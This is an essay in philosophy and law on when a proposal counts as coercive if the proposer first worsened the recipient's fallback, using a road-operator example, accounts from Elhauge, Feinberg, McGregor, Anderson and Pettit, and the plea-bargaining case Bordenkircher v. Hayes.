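Even people who judge policies by total welfare often assume rights of this kind. Cato Unbound's *Coercion as a Political Concept* (2007) says that economists mostly take it for granted that the police may not torture people, even if torture increased total welfare. It adds that economists have no special insight into which natural rights exist or how strong they are. Each of the operator's offers increases total welfare, because the resident gains 5 and the operator receives a task he values. Someone who objects to the sequence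 anyway must be relying on something other than mutual gain.

Natural rights are clearest in cases that few people need help judging. They forbid the beating, but they don't determine who may use a link road, how long a free shuttle must run, or what notice its passengers should get. Those questions depend on laws, contracts and customs, which a proposer may be able to change.

### The five cases

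| Case | Her welfare if she refuses (*R*) | What he owes her (*E*) | Gap | Threat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked access | 60 | 100 | 40 | yes |
| Ended favour | 60 | 60 | 0 | no |
| Neglect | 60 | 100 if he had to maintain the track, otherwise 60 | 40 or 0 | depends on his duty |
| Dependence | 80 | 100 if he must make good her lost transport, otherwise 80 | 20 or 0 | depends on his duty |
| Cost-saving | 60 | 60 | 0 | no |

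Blocked access is clearly a threat, but Wertheimer's second condition is harder to apply. The resident has 65 if she accepts the first offer and 60 if she refuses, so refusing leaves her only 5 worse off. If this difference decided whether she had a reasonable choice, the operator could make his proposal less coercive by charging more. At a price of 19 instead of 15, refusing would leave her only 1 worse off. It makes more sense to ask whether she could reasonably put up with 60, and whether she has another way to get the barrier removed. If a letter to the council would clear the track within days, the operator has threatened her but hardly coerced her. If she would have to spend years in court, she has little choice but to deal with him.

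We can now answer the neglect case, which we could not do with the subtraction baseline. A council contractor whose job is to maintain the track is threatening the resident when he says he will repair it only if she does a task in return. A neighbour who owns the right machinery and says the same is making her an offer, unless we think neighbours have a duty to help when they easily can.

In the dependence case, the judge must decide whether the operator owes the resident anything because she relied on him. If he encouraged her to give up her own transport, or knew that she was doing so and kept quiet about his plans, he plausibly should not leave her worse off than she was before the shuttle. That puts *E* at 100, however long he waits between stopping the shuttle and naming his terms. If she gave up her transport without his knowledge, he may owe her little more than reasonable notice.

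The ended-favour and cost-saving cases get the same verdict, because in both the operator closes a road he owns, and the resident's rights do not depend on why he closed it. An operator who would have kept the road open had he been unable to sell access is therefore judged the same as one who closed it to save money and only later thought of selling access.

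## Ask whether the fallback was worsened for the sake of the proposal

One operator might close his road to sell access back to a resident, while another might close his to save money. The resident ends up in the same position either way, and neither operator violates her rights. Anyone who wants to treat the operators differently has to look at why each closed his road. Zimmerman's doubts about ignoring intentions came from a story about two prosecutors.

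Prosecutor A believes he has a strong case and charges a man with trafficking in heroin. He then realizes the man could give evidence against his accomplices, and offers to let him plead guilty to possession in exchange for it. Prosecutor B believes his case is weak on both charges but knows the defendant doesn't realize how weak. He brings the trafficking charge to scare the defendant into pleading guilty to possession. Both prosecutors make an offer, since each defendant would rather face the lesser charge, and both created the situation that makes the offer welcome. Zimmerman thinks only B's offer is coercive, because only B brought the charge in order to make the defendant vulnerable to a bargain.

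But the two prosecutors differ in more than their intentions. B has a weak case and exploits the defendant's ignorance, and either fact might explain why we disapprove. Suppose B's case were as strong as A's, and he added the trafficking charge only to get a plea. This is closer to real plea bargaining, for which courts have their own rules, and it is less obvious that B would be coercing the defendant.

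Zimmerman considers describing the difference without mentioning intentions, by saying that A would have brought the serious charge anyway and B would not. He replies that we can't tell what each would have done without knowing what he intended. That may be true of the prosecutors, but asking what someone intended can give a different answer from asking what he would otherwise have done. An operator might close his road purely to sell access, a day before an inspector would have made him close it. And a council of nine might close a road with no shared purpose, though they would have left it open if they had been unable to charge for access.

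### If the proposer could not have made the threat

In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, the American law professor Elhauge (2016) bases a general test for coercion on what the proposer would have done anyway. A threat is *contrived* if the proposer would not have carried out the threatened act had he been unable to make the threat. If the proposer would have done it regardless, he is giving an *uncontrived warning*. Elhauge counts a contrived threat as coercive when carrying it out would leave the recipient significantly worse off. He applies the test only to threats of lawful acts, because judges can condemn threats of illegal acts without it.

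Elhauge's leading example is a court case from 1902. Fishermen agreed in San Francisco to work a season in Alaska for $50 each plus two cents a salmon. In Alaska, they threatened to stop work unless the company raised the $50 to $100. The company could not find replacements in time, so it agreed, but the court refused to enforce the new terms. On the court's findings, the threat was contrived, because the men would have kept fishing if they had no hope of a raise. Stopping would have meant losing their wages, paying for their own passage home and risking a claim for damages. Elhauge then supposes that another firm in Alaska had offered them $90. They would have taken that offer, so telling the company they would leave would have been a warning, and the company would have been better off paying $100 than losing its crew.

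The difference lies in how the proposer ranks three outcomes: getting what he demands, leaving things as they are, and carrying out the threat. Suppose the road operator announces in advance that he will close his road unless the resident performs both tasks.

| Case | She performs both tasks | He leaves things as they are | He closes the road | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ended favour | +36 | 0 | −5 | contrived threat |
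| Cost-saving | +36 | 0 | +10 | uncontrived warning |

Elhauge says a ban on warnings would hurt both sides. If the cost-saving operator can't bargain, he closes the road and the resident drops to 60, although she would rather do the tasks and keep 70. A ban on contrived threats, by contrast, leaves her with what she already had.

Such a ban hurts a proposer who is already in a position to threaten, but Elhauge argues that he too gains from it in the long run. A company that expects its crews to demand double pay once they reach Alaska will offer them less at the outset, and may not invest in a cannery, as this one had done with $150,000. The proposer also doesn't need a threat to get a change that benefits the two parties overall, because he can pay for it. For instance, the road operator could pay the resident 16 for each task, and both would gain.

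This argument about the long run fits people who negotiate a contract better than it fits the resident, who paid nothing for the link road and so had no price to adjust. Elhauge's point about the number of threats does apply to the resident's case. If judges enforce promises obtained by contrived threats, people gain from making such threats and will make more of them. If judges don't, the proposer has no reason to make the threat, and the threatened act does not happen either. When a warning is uncontrived, refusing to enforce the bargain prevents the bargain but not the act the proposer warned of.

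For the same reason, Elhauge does not ask whether the proposer would have carried out his threat. Oren Bar-Gill and Omri Ben-Shahar had argued that courts should enforce agreements obtained by credible threats. Elhauge replies that a threat can be both credible and contrived. A supplier might withhold deliveries one day at a time, losing money each day, because he expects the customer to give in soon. His threat is credible, but it is also contrived, because he would not have withheld the first delivery without the prospect of a better price.

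Nozick's slave owner is an awkward case for this approach. The next beating would have happened without his proposal, which makes the proposal an uncontrived warning. Elhauge accepts such results when the threatened act is immoral but lawful. He argues that if the law stops the parties from bargaining over the act, the act takes place anyway, so the remedy is to penalize the act itself. This is a good reason to let the slave make the deal, but a much weaker reason to think the owner isn't coercing him.

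### From the threatened act to the earlier closure

The fishermen made their threat while the company still had a crew, but in the five road cases the operator has usually lowered the resident's fallback before he proposes anything. Suppose that in the blocked-access case he pays the whole cost of the barrier when he builds it in March. By April he has no reason to take it down, and would leave it up even if he could never sell access. The test would therefore treat his proposal as a warning if we applied it only to April, but as a threat if we applied it to March, because he would never have spent 5 on a barrier he couldn't profit from.

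Elhauge already takes some earlier steps into account. To make a threat to break his contract more believable, a supplier might run up debts so that he could not pay damages, or let his costs rise until the contract loses him money. Elhauge counts the later threat as contrived if the supplier would not have done this without the prospect of making a threat. He contrasts this with the economist Thomas Schelling's definition of a warning, which depends on whether, immediately before speaking, the speaker had an interest in carrying out the act. Under that definition, the supplier appears to be giving a warning, because his debts are already in place when he speaks.

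These steps make a threat more believable. We can extend Elhauge's test by asking the same question about any act that lowers the recipient's fallback, whether or not a threat follows. Let *W* be what the recipient would have had if the proposer could not base any proposal on her worse fallback, and let *R* be what she gets if she refuses. She has a *contrived fallback* when *R* < *W*. In the ended-favour case, *W* is 100, because the operator would have left his road open, and *R* is 60.

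Here the judge keeps the operator and his link road in the comparison and removes only the operator's chance to sell. Subtracting everything the operator did would also remove the link road along with the closure, leaving the resident at 60. The operator gains nothing by waiting, since a closure he made ten years ago for the sake of a sale is just as contrived.

The comparison can also reflect uncertainty about what the operator would have done. Elhauge discusses a couple who wanted to cancel their purchase of a house and threatened to resell it to someone chosen to lower the value of the developer's neighbouring land. They might have sold to such a buyer anyway, but the threat turned a possibility into a certainty, so it was contrived. Had they truthfully told him that the odds of this were even, that would have been a warning. Similarly, if there was an even chance that the operator would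 have closed his road anyway, *W* is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80, and the contrived part of the resident's loss is 20.

### Being known to refuse

Decision theorists, who study how a rational agent should choose, reach a similar test from the recipient's side. One can draw extortion as a short game in which the proposer either leaves the default situation alone or makes a threat. If he makes one, the recipient surrenders or resists, and if she resists, he carries out the threat or drops it. The game is extortion when:

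- the proposer likes her surrender best;
- she likes surrendering less than the default;
- carrying out the threat would leave the proposer worse off than the default, and worse off than dropping it;
- it would also leave her worse off than the default.

A plain threat to block the public track meets all four conditions. The resident has 100 by default, 70 if she surrenders and 60 if the operator carries out the threat. The operator's corresponding payoffs are 0, 36 and −5. If her default were 60, the same moves would count as trade, since she would gain by accepting and lose nothing by refusing. The third condition restates Elhauge's ranking, and a cost-saving operator fails it because he gains 10 by closing.

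So the label depends on the default, which people dispute. When a company wants to cut pay, the union can say that the default is the usual wage. The managers can say that the default is a profitable company, and that wages have to fall when the industry declines. A comment under *Implicit extortion*, a post about how learning agents respond to pressure, suggests avoiding this argument by asking how the recipient's reputation affects her. If others expect her to pay, she is worse off in extortion but better off in trade.

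In the blocked-access case, an operator who expects the resident to accept both offers gains 31 by blocking the track, so he blocks it and she ends up with 70. If he knew that she always refuses, blocking it would lose him 5, so he would leave it open and she would keep 100. The blocking and the sale together are therefore extortion. The cost-saving operator closes his road whatever he expects her to do. A reputation for refusing would leave her with 60 instead of 70, so he is trading.

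This resembles Elhauge's point about the number of threats. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, someone who gives in to extortion encourages others to extort her too, whereas someone who bargains successfully encourages others to trade with her.

Her reputation may make no difference if the proposer has many victims. Suppose fifty residents use the track and forty-nine of them will pay. The operator will put up his barrier whatever the fiftieth's reputation, which leaves her with 60 if she refuses and 70 if she accepts. If the judge considers only her reputation, the proposal looks like trade. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* contrasts one extorter facing many victims, where extortion is hard to resist, with many possible extorters facing one target, who has good reason to refuse. The judge could ask how the residents would do if all of them were known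 to refuse. Elhauge's test avoids the problem, because an operator who can't make the proposal to anyone has no reason to build the barrier.

### Mixed, hidden and manufactured reasons

People often have several reasons for what they do. Suppose closing the road saves the operator 1 and selling access brings him 36. He was probably thinking mainly of the sale, but he would have closed the road anyway, so the resident's fallback is not contrived. A small change in his accounts would reverse that verdict, because if closing the road cost him 1 instead, he would have done it only for the sale.

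The judge can avoid some of this sharpness by asking when and how far the proposer would have closed the road anyway. If he would have closed it only at night, leaving the resident with 85, 25 of her 40 lost units are contrived. If he would have closed it two years later, the whole loss is contrived for those two years.

People who care about purpose itself will want a harsher judgment of the operator who saves 1. Nozick considers a partial motive enough, and Grant Lamond would likewise look at how the proposer is using the unwelcome consequence. Elhauge would reply that this resident would have had 60 anyway, and that voiding her bargain would not reopen the road.

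Stephen White complains that blackmailers shift a responsibility onto the victim, and his complaint may also fit some closures better than others. If an operator closes his road only so that the resident will pay to have it reopened, he has created a problem just for her to solve. But if he has his own use for the closure, asking her to pay more than it is worth to him looks more like ordinary selling.

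Nobody can observe what the operator would have done. Elhauge notes that judges applying contract law look for an "objectively demonstrable reason", such as a rise in costs, and don't accept anger or spite as one. A proposer can easily fake anger, and he may also work himself into a real rage to make his threats more convincing. Under this rule, a judge will sometimes void a bargain with someone who really would have acted out of spite, even though the recipient might have preferred the bargain to the spiteful act.

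In the road case, the best evidence would probably be financial. The judge can ask what the closure cost the operator before he sold anything, and whether he also closed roads whose users had nothing he wanted. The operator may exaggerate his savings, but if he closed only the road used by the one person whose work he needed, that would be harder to explain.

None of this helps a recipient who doesn't realize that someone is pressuring her. *Implicit extortion* describes someone who never states a threat but does harm whenever the target fails to do what he wants. He might run a smear campaign every time a company changes its product, until the company concludes that its customers dislike change. A reputation for refusing can't help the company if it doesn't know there is anything to refuse. Software meant to recognize threats has the same difficulty when no threat is stated.

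A proposer who knows about the test can try to give himself a reason to worsen the fallback. Suppose the operator signs a contract that makes him pay a friend 20 a month for as long as anyone drives on the link road for free. Closing the road would then save him money, but he would never have signed without the prospect of a sale, so the fallback is still contrived. The case is harder if a nearby hotel pays him 6 a month to keep the road closed. Closing then gains him 1 after his costs, which is a real benefit. But he might never have approached the hotel if he hadn't wanted an excuse, so the judge would have to work out whether he would have received the hotel's money otherwise.

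Elhauge cites a court that simplified this problem by accepting only reasons "outside the control of the party seeking the modification". This rule makes it much harder to manufacture a reason. It would also reject many honest reasons, such as an owner's decision to turn his road into a vegetable garden, because the owner controls that decision.

### Harm done with no sale in mind

The test also misses proposers who do wrong first and only later think of making an offer. Suppose a builder dumps rubble on the public track to save the cost of taking it to a tip. A month later he realizes that the resident will perform tasks to have it removed. He would have dumped the rubble even if he could never have made her an offer, so her fallback is not contrived. For the same reason, a reputation for refusing such offers would not have protected her.

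Yet he had no right to dump it there, and charging her for its removal seems about as bad as charging her to lift a barrier. Comparing her position with what she was entitled to gives the right answer, while using contrivance as the only test would give the wrong one. Elhauge avoids this problem because he leaves unlawful acts to other rules. The same problem arises with a kidnapper who carries a man to an island out of spite and only afterwards thinks of offering him a job.

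### The five cases

| Case | What worsening the fallback does for the operator, before any sale | Her welfare if he could never have sold to her (*W*) | If she refuses (*R*) | Contrived fallback? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked access | costs 5 | 100 | 60 | yes |
| Ended favour | costs 5 | 100 | 60 | yes |
| Neglect | saves the upkeep | 60, or 100 if he would have kept the track up | 60 | usually no |
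| Dependence | depends on why he ran the shuttle | 100, 140 or 80 | 80 | depends on his plans |
| Cost-saving | saves 10 | 60 | 60 | no |

In the neglect case, the operator probably didn't worsen the fallback for the sake of the proposal, because most operators would let a track decay if they gained nothing by repairing it. But he did if he used to maintain the track for his own lorries and stopped only when he noticed that the resident would pay.

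In the dependence case, the operator may have started the shuttle so that he could charge for it once the resident had given up her own transport. Without that prospect he wouldn't have started it, and she would have 100. If he started it for some other reason and would otherwise have kept running it for free, she would have 140. Her fallback of 80 is contrived in both situations, but not if the shuttle became too expensive and he would have had to stop it anyway.

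The reputation test gives a different answer for the operator who planned to charge all along. If he knew the resident would refuse, he would never start the shuttle, and she would have 100. If he expects her to accept, she ends up with 110, so she gains by being known to accept. But once she depends on him, she will accept any task whose burden to her is less than 60, since refusing leaves her at 80. If the burden is more than 40, she ends up below 100 and would have done better with a reputation for refusing. Whether this counts as extortion therefore depends on how much work he demands, although he makes her dependent in the same way whatever he asks.

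This test differs most clearly from the earlier ones in the ended-favour and cost-saving cases. The operator who closes his road at a loss has contrived the resident's fallback, while the one who saves 10 by closing it has not. This matches the common suspicion of someone who takes away a favour only to sell it back, without giving the resident a right to the favour.

Elhauge draws a similar conclusion from a dispute over California's highways. The state could lawfully have banned truckers from its roads, but instead it let them in only if they agreed to become common carriers. At the time, they had a constitutional right not to be forced into that status. Elhauge thinks the Supreme Court was right to strike down the condition, because California needed the trucks and would have let them in without it. The state's power to ban truckers did not settle whether it could use the threat of a ban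 to get something else.

An obvious objection is that almost every toll gate would fail the same test. An owner who puts a gate on an existing road would not have built the gate if he couldn't charge, and each driver would be better off if the owner knew that nobody would ever pay. Some roads exist only because their owners expected tolls, and drivers wouldn't have those roads without the chance to charge. The link road, which was free at first, isn't one of them. But if the law never let its owner start charging, other landowners might not grant free access to begin with, which would hurt people like her.

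To condemn the ended favour without condemning every new toll, we need a way to judge the price. In contract cases, Elhauge treats part of a demand as contrived if the proposer would have settled for less. If metal prices rise, a supplier may truthfully say that he can no longer deliver castings at 50 cents. But if his rivals sell them for 55, his refusal to deliver for less than 75 is contrived. By the same reasoning, even the cost-saving operator might be asking too much if he demands two tasks when he would have reopened his road for one.

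The judge can use the rivals' price for comparison, but the resident has no second road whose price she could look up. Elhauge concedes that his test gives no answer when two parties bargain over a gain that neither could get elsewhere. Any price above the seller's minimum looks contrived by the seller, and any price below the buyer's maximum looks contrived by the buyer.

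## Ask who controls the options

When two people can get what they want only from each other, asking what either would otherwise have done may not settle what price is fair. In the road cases, though, the resident needs the operator much more than he needs her. Some philosophers think a judge should begin with this imbalance, by asking what power the proposer has over the recipient and, in some accounts, how he got it. If the judge doesn't need to choose a baseline first, the proposer may have no baseline to manipulate.

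### Feinberg's option-switches

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg pictured a person's options as railway tracks. A robber's victim wants the track on which she keeps both her money and her life, and the robber has closed it. In Feinberg's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a coercer has interfered with his victim's options "to acquire control of the relevant option-switches". This control lets him prevent her from both refusing his demand and escaping the consequence he threatens. The definition also requires that the coercer make a demand and threaten to cause or not prevent something unwelcome, that there be evidence the threat is credible, and that the victim comply at least partly to avoid the consequence.

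The intervention can come long before the proposal. An operator who put up his barrier ten years ago still controls the switch. *Coercion, compulsion, force* (2026), a teaching handout on Feinberg, gives an example close to baseline manipulation, in which a chemical company creates the danger that leads homeowners to "consent" to sell. Feinberg usually treats illness and poverty as circumstances in which people consent, not as forces that cancel their consent, but he makes an exception when the person seeking consent wrongfully produced those conditions.

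To apply this condition, the judge must find out who changed the resident's options, whether that person can still open or close them, and whether she could refuse him and still get to work. The phrase "to acquire control" could describe the operator's aim or only the result. The cost-saving operator gained control of the resident's access without seeking it, and in the neglect case the operator moved no switch.

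Feinberg also measures how strongly a proposal pushes someone to comply:

pressure = cost of the threatened consequence − cost of the demand.

He rates the burden of meeting a demand from 1, for pouring a cup of coffee, to 10, for betraying one's comrades. Threats range from withdrawing a friendship to detonating a nuclear bomb. The pressure is greatest when the threat is terrible and the demand is trivial.

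In the blocked-access case, the resident would lose 20 by going without half the track and 15 by doing the task, so the first offer puts a pressure of 5 on her. In the dependence case, she would lose 60 without the shuttle and 30 by doing the tasks, so the pressure is 30.

This measure doesn't depend on a baseline. Let *b* be her welfare with the benefit and no task, *A* her welfare if she accepts, and *R* her welfare if she refuses. Then

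pressure = (*b* − *R*) − (*b* − *A*) = *A* − *R*.

The baseline *b* cancels out, so the operator can't reduce the pressure by redefining *b*. But the same calculation makes a tempting offer look coercive. If a stranger offers the resident something worth 50 for a task that costs her 15, the pressure on her is 35, which is more than the operator puts on her in any of the five cases.

The judge also has to decide whose values to use. In one of Feinberg's cases, a man is terrified of being patted on the back, and someone threatens to pat him unless he signs over most of his possessions. The threat coerces him by his own values, but a court might not recognize a pat as harm. Feinberg would use the recipient's values if only the recipient's interests are at stake, and an external standard if other people would suffer, as when a soldier reveals secrets under torture.

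Feinberg accepts that some offers coerce. Before the rich man offers to pay for her child's treatment, the poor woman has no way to prevent the child's death. The offer gives her one, so Feinberg thinks it increases her freedom overall and coerces her at the same time. He would let the rich man use her consent as a defence to a criminal charge, but would not let him sue her for breaking the agreement.

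### Bargaining power, whatever its source

Joan McGregor holds that someone can coerce a recipient whose weakness he did not cause, as long as he takes advantage of her dependence on him and of his influence over whether something seriously bad happens to her.

In her dissertation, *A Critical Analysis of "Coercion" and its Application to Contract Law* (1985), McGregor criticizes the usual practice of comparing a proposal with the recipient's status quo. She thinks the comparison might be legitimate in a perfectly competitive market, where a buyer who dislikes one seller's terms can go to another. In other markets, one party's status quo may be much stronger than the other's, and this difference is a source of bargaining power. In *Bargaining Advantages and Coercion in the Market* (1988), she complains that other accounts of coercion leave out such facts about markets.

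This account needs less history than the others. The judge has to know whether the resident has another way to travel, what she would suffer without one, and whether the operator used these facts to set his terms. The operator gains nothing by putting up the barrier and then waiting to make his offer, because the barrier's date is irrelevant. For the same reason, the judge can't distinguish him from an operator who let the track decay. On this account, both of Zimmerman's island factory owners would also be coercing the castaway if they took advantage of his hunger.

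Much then depends on what counts as a serious evil. McGregor's examples include the loss of life, health or security. Suppose the resident suffers such a loss when her welfare falls below 70. Refusing would leave her at 60 in four of the cases, so those meet the condition. Refusing would leave her at 80 in the dependence case, so that case does not meet it, even though it is the one in which the operator made her depend on him.

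If the threshold were 50, none of the five cases would qualify. An operator who knew this could take away half of her 100 units and sell them back to her. A fixed minimum is hard for him to move, but it doesn't protect anything above it. He could also leave open a long, muddy footpath and claim that she doesn't depend on him.

### Power that someone has built up

In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, Anderson (2010) returns to the prevailing view before Nozick, that coercion is the use of power to constrain or disable people, whether or not they feel pressured. His central examples are killing, injuring, shackling and confining. He extends the idea to denying people food, shelter or tools, and suggests that exclusion from banking and credit may be a newer form of the same power.

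For Anderson, even a small parking fine is coercive because of the power behind it. A driver who ignores the fine faces increasing penalties, and the state can eventually stop him from doing almost anything. A private club may charge its members far more for breaking a rule, but a member who doesn't care about belonging can ignore the penalty.

Anderson also considers how the power arose. Someone who finds a person in a deep hole can demand a lot to rescue her, but Anderson sees a much greater social concern when someone digs the hole and pushes her in. On his account, the coercer either creates an imbalance of power or exploits one that is not the victim's fault. A slow build-up of control would therefore count against the road operator.

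Anderson looks beyond the threat itself to judge whether it is credible. Suppose Smith demands $50 from Jones and threatens to smash Jones's car with a sledgehammer if he refuses. We need to know whether Jones could lock the car in a garage, retaliate or call the police, and what Smith would lose by smashing it. In the blocked-access case, a judge could ask whether the resident can get the barrier removed and what the operator would lose by resisting. Putting up the barrier left him 5 worse off and her 40 worse off, so he can carry out his threat with little loss to himself.

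Anderson's earlier paper, *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, adds that giving in may leave the coercer at least as powerful as before. This is easy to miss if one judges each offer separately. Once the resident has regained both halves of her access, her welfare has risen from 60 to 70, but the operator could still close the track again and demand a third task.

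Anderson thinks making an offer does not generally involve the kind of power he has in mind, but refusing to trade can if one person or a few colluders control something crucial, such as food, water, housing or employment. Blocking the track is therefore coercive if the resident has no other practical way to reach work and market, but it may be only an inconvenience if she has several other routes.

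The dependence case is harder for this approach. The operator forces nobody to do anything. He adds a shuttle and names his terms only after the resident has given up her own transport. Anderson could call this coercion if the shuttle had become essential to her, but he would have to decide whether she was at fault for relying on it. Anderson's approach is even less suited to an operator who controls many small things. Such an operator might adjust fares, timetables and parking charges each time the resident refuses him, until agreeing is the easiest course, without ever preventing her from doing anything important.

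### Power that nobody has used

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that a person can be unfree even if nobody interferes with her. In *Republicanism* (1997), he says that one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere in her choices arbitrarily, without having to take account of her interests. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all his life, but he remains unfree because he depends on the master's goodwill. Pettit calls the opposite condition freedom as non-domination.

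On Pettit's view, a slave is unfree even if his master never uses his power. Lovett (2024), in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion*, also starts from relationships such as master and slave, but uses them to argue that coercion is objectionable because it creates asymmetries of power and so subordinates one person to another.

For Pettit, interference makes someone's choices worse. An ordinary offer or reward is not interference, because the recipient keeps the options she had and gains another. But Pettit does count it as interference when a pharmacist will sell an urgently needed medicine only on extortionate terms, because those terms are worse than the patient could expect by accepted standards.

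A judge using Pettit's view would ask what the operator could do to the resident and what would stop him. The evidence might include a contract with a notice period, a rival road, or a council that enforces its rules. The judge need not wait for a proposal, because in the dependence case the resident is exposed to the operator's power from the day she gives up her own transport, even if he never charges her. A proposer therefore hides nothing by delaying his demand, but he might set up a complaints panel, appoint its members himself, and claim that it checks his power.

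The table applies the four accounts to the cases, assuming for McGregor that serious harm begins below 70 and that the operator takes advantage of it.

| Case | Feinberg: did he take control of the switch? | McGregor: does she face a serious evil? | Anderson: does he use power to disable her? | Pettit: can he interfere unchecked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked access | yes | yes | yes, if she has no other practical route | yes, unless the council would stop him |
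| Ended favour | yes | yes | yes, if she has no other practical route | yes, if withdrawing a favour is interference |
| Neglect | no | yes | probably not | only if failing to repair is interference |
| Dependence | partly, since she gave up her own transport | no | unclear | yes, once she relies on him |
| Cost-saving | yes, though perhaps not on purpose | yes | yes, if she has no other practical route | yes, if closing his own road is interference |

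### Hard bargains and harmless offers

McGregor's account seems to count too much as coercion. Suppose only one person has a kidney that would save a patient's life, and he asks for a large payment. The patient depends on him, faces a serious evil, and agrees to pay because of it. If asking a high price counts as taking advantage, then on McGregor's account he is coercing the patient. Zwolinski argued against Hale in *Are Markets Coercive?* that refusing to give a kidney should not count as coercion. Many people would say the same about offering to sell one, though they might still think the price exploitative.

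We can't tell from Pettit's account whether a particular proposal coerced anyone. Suppose an operator who could block the track with impunity pays the resident 16 for a task that costs her 15, and she accepts because she wants the money. He has as much power over her as an operator who threatens to block it. To decide whether the agreement binds her, the judge needs to know whether fear of that power affected her answer.

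McGregor and Anderson both object only if the stronger party makes some use of his position. In one of Anderson's examples, a large man and a small, unarmed woman can deal with each other on equal terms if he gives her meaningful assurance that he won't use his strength against her. Pettit's view seems more useful for deciding how much control anyone may have over other people's options than for judging an existing agreement.

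### Baselines under other names

These accounts may still depend on baselines, even though they don't start from one. To call the lack of a medicine an "evil" rather than the absence of a benefit, we need some idea of how well a person should be doing. Judging "dependence" also requires a standard for what counts as an acceptable alternative.

Pettit accepts that context sets the baseline for deciding whether an act worsens someone's choices. If that baseline is the customary price, a pharmacist with enough influence could raise that price over several years and then call his terms normal. He would be changing the predictive baseline, as the drug supplier did by stopping sales.

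Anderson quotes J. R. Lucas's definition of force, which includes preventing a man from doing what he "otherwise could have done by himself alone". This compares the man's situation with one in which nobody stopped him, much as the subtraction baseline does, although Anderson says his approach needs no baseline to identify threats. Anderson also describes economic power as the ability to deny people goods on terms that reflect their true costs, which introduces a standard for prices.

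Feinberg tried several baselines on cases that included a drowning swimmer and Nozick's slave. According to *Coercion, compulsion, force*, he concluded that any baseline that gave the right answer did so "accidentally rather than necessarily". His pressure formula avoids this problem by comparing only acceptance with refusal, but the judge then needs the option-switch condition to distinguish the operator from a generous stranger.

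The proposer can move some of these hidden baselines more easily than others. He can change a customary price by charging more for long enough, but he can't change how much food the resident needs or the fact that she could use the track before he blocked it.

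## How courts handle a baseline set in advance

Governments control many things that people can't get anywhere else, such as building permits, welfare payments and the decision to drop a criminal charge. They also write many of the rules that determine what happens to someone who refuses their terms. In the United States, people who object to such terms often rely on the doctrine of *unconstitutional conditions*, which sometimes bars a government from making a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right, even if it could withhold the benefit altogether.

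It is hard to say when a condition on a government benefit goes too far. The government owes nobody most of these benefits, so a test like Wertheimer's would treat nearly every condition as an offer. *Unconstitutional Conditions and the Constitutional Text* argues that the case law has no coherent account of the limit. Elhauge notes that the Supreme Court has twice struck down conditions while admitting that it could not say where the line was.

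### Kreimer's three baselines

Kreimer (1984), in *Allocational Sanctions*, proposed judging conditions on government benefits by a mixture of three baselines:

- history: what the recipient received before;
- equality: what other people in her position receive;
- prediction: what the government would have given her if it could not impose the condition.

Suppose a city pays tenants a housing grant of $200 a month, then announces that it will stop paying any tenant who keeps criticizing the mayor. For a tenant who has been criticizing the mayor, this is a threat whether the baseline is what she used to get, what her neighbours still get, or what the city would presumably have paid her if it had no way to buy her silence.

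A patient city could get around each of these baselines. It could lower the historical baseline by cancelling the grant, waiting a year and bringing it back with the condition attached, or by awarding every grant for only one year so that it never takes anything away. It could lower the equality baseline by ending the grant for everyone and then offering it to the dozen tenants who write to the newspapers. A tenant who refused would be treated no worse than most of her neighbours, who would also get nothing. The predictive baseline is harder to move because it depends on what the city would really have done. But the council can influence the evidence, for example by recording in its minutes that it would rather abolish the grant than pay it without conditions.

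Elhauge would set the baseline only by predicting what the government would otherwise do, and would use past payments merely as evidence for that prediction. Kreimer wants history to count for its own sake because people rely on benefits they already receive. Elhauge replies that if the government is about to end a benefit, forbidding it to bargain leaves those people with nothing. That is a good reply when a court can tell what the government was about to do, but when it can't, a historical baseline at least rests on payments that anyone can look up.

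Whether a condition is labeled an offer or a threat can decide how closely a court examines it. Simons (1989) argues in *Offers, Threats, and Unconstitutional Conditions* that courts should examine a pure threat as strictly as a direct penalty on the right, and a pure offer less strictly.

### A life sentence for refusing five years

A Kentucky grand jury indicted Paul Lewis Hayes for passing a forged cheque for $88.30, an offence that carried two to ten years in prison. The prosecutor offered to recommend five years if Hayes pleaded guilty. If Hayes did not "save the court the inconvenience and necessity of a trial", the prosecutor would go back to the grand jury and charge him as a habitual criminal. Hayes had two earlier felony convictions, so this charge carried a mandatory life sentence. Hayes refused, the prosecutor brought the new charge, and Hayes received a life sentence.

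In *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Hayes's sentence by five votes to four. Nobody disputed that the evidence justified the heavier charge, and the prosecutor had said at the start of the negotiations that he would bring it if Hayes did not plead guilty. The majority reasoned that the case would be no different if the grand jury had charged Hayes as a habitual criminal from the outset and the prosecutor had then offered to drop that charge.

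The majority was right that it should not matter whether the threat or the harm comes first, as with the barrier across the track. But it used this point to approve both versions. In effect, its baseline was the heaviest charge the evidence would support. Against that baseline, five years is a generous offer, and a court has no reason to ask why Hayes was facing life.

Justice Blackmun, writing for three dissenters, would have held the prosecutor to the charge he was originally content to bring. He recognized that this would encourage prosecutors to bring the heaviest charge first and bargain down, but he preferred it because a prosecutor would then have to justify the heavier charge in public from the beginning. Justice Powell dissented separately. He thought the prosecutor had at first judged a life sentence unnecessary and later sought one only to discourage Hayes from exercising his right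 to a trial.

Elhauge reads the decision as consistent with his own test for contrived threats. He argues that the Court lacked enough evidence that the habitual-criminal charge was contrived, and would probably have objected if the prosecutor had added it without notice after the talks failed. This seems generous to the majority, because the prosecutor had first charged only the forgery and later agreed in court that he had tied the life sentence to Hayes's plea. That is better evidence than most defendants will have, though it doesn't prove what he would have done without plea bargaining.

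A comparison with one prosecutor's earlier choice may also be too narrow. The legal scholar Albert Alschuler argues that American courts impose longer sentences after trial than they would if nobody could plea bargain. If so, the whole system has made trial a worse fallback for every defendant who wants one, and holding each prosecutor to his first charge would not correct that. Other scholars and some judges dispute the claim. Elhauge takes no side, but accepts that if it is true, plea bargaining in general would fail his test.

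*Systemic Coercion* analyses Hayes's case as an unconstitutional condition, in which leniency depended on giving up the right to a trial. Courts have mostly not taken this approach, a gap that Levine, Nash and Schapiro (2024) describe in *The Unconstitutional Conditions Vacuum in Criminal Procedure*. Slobogin and Weisburd (2024) observe that courts in criminal cases often treat a decision as voluntary despite strong psychological pressure, even when the government caused it.

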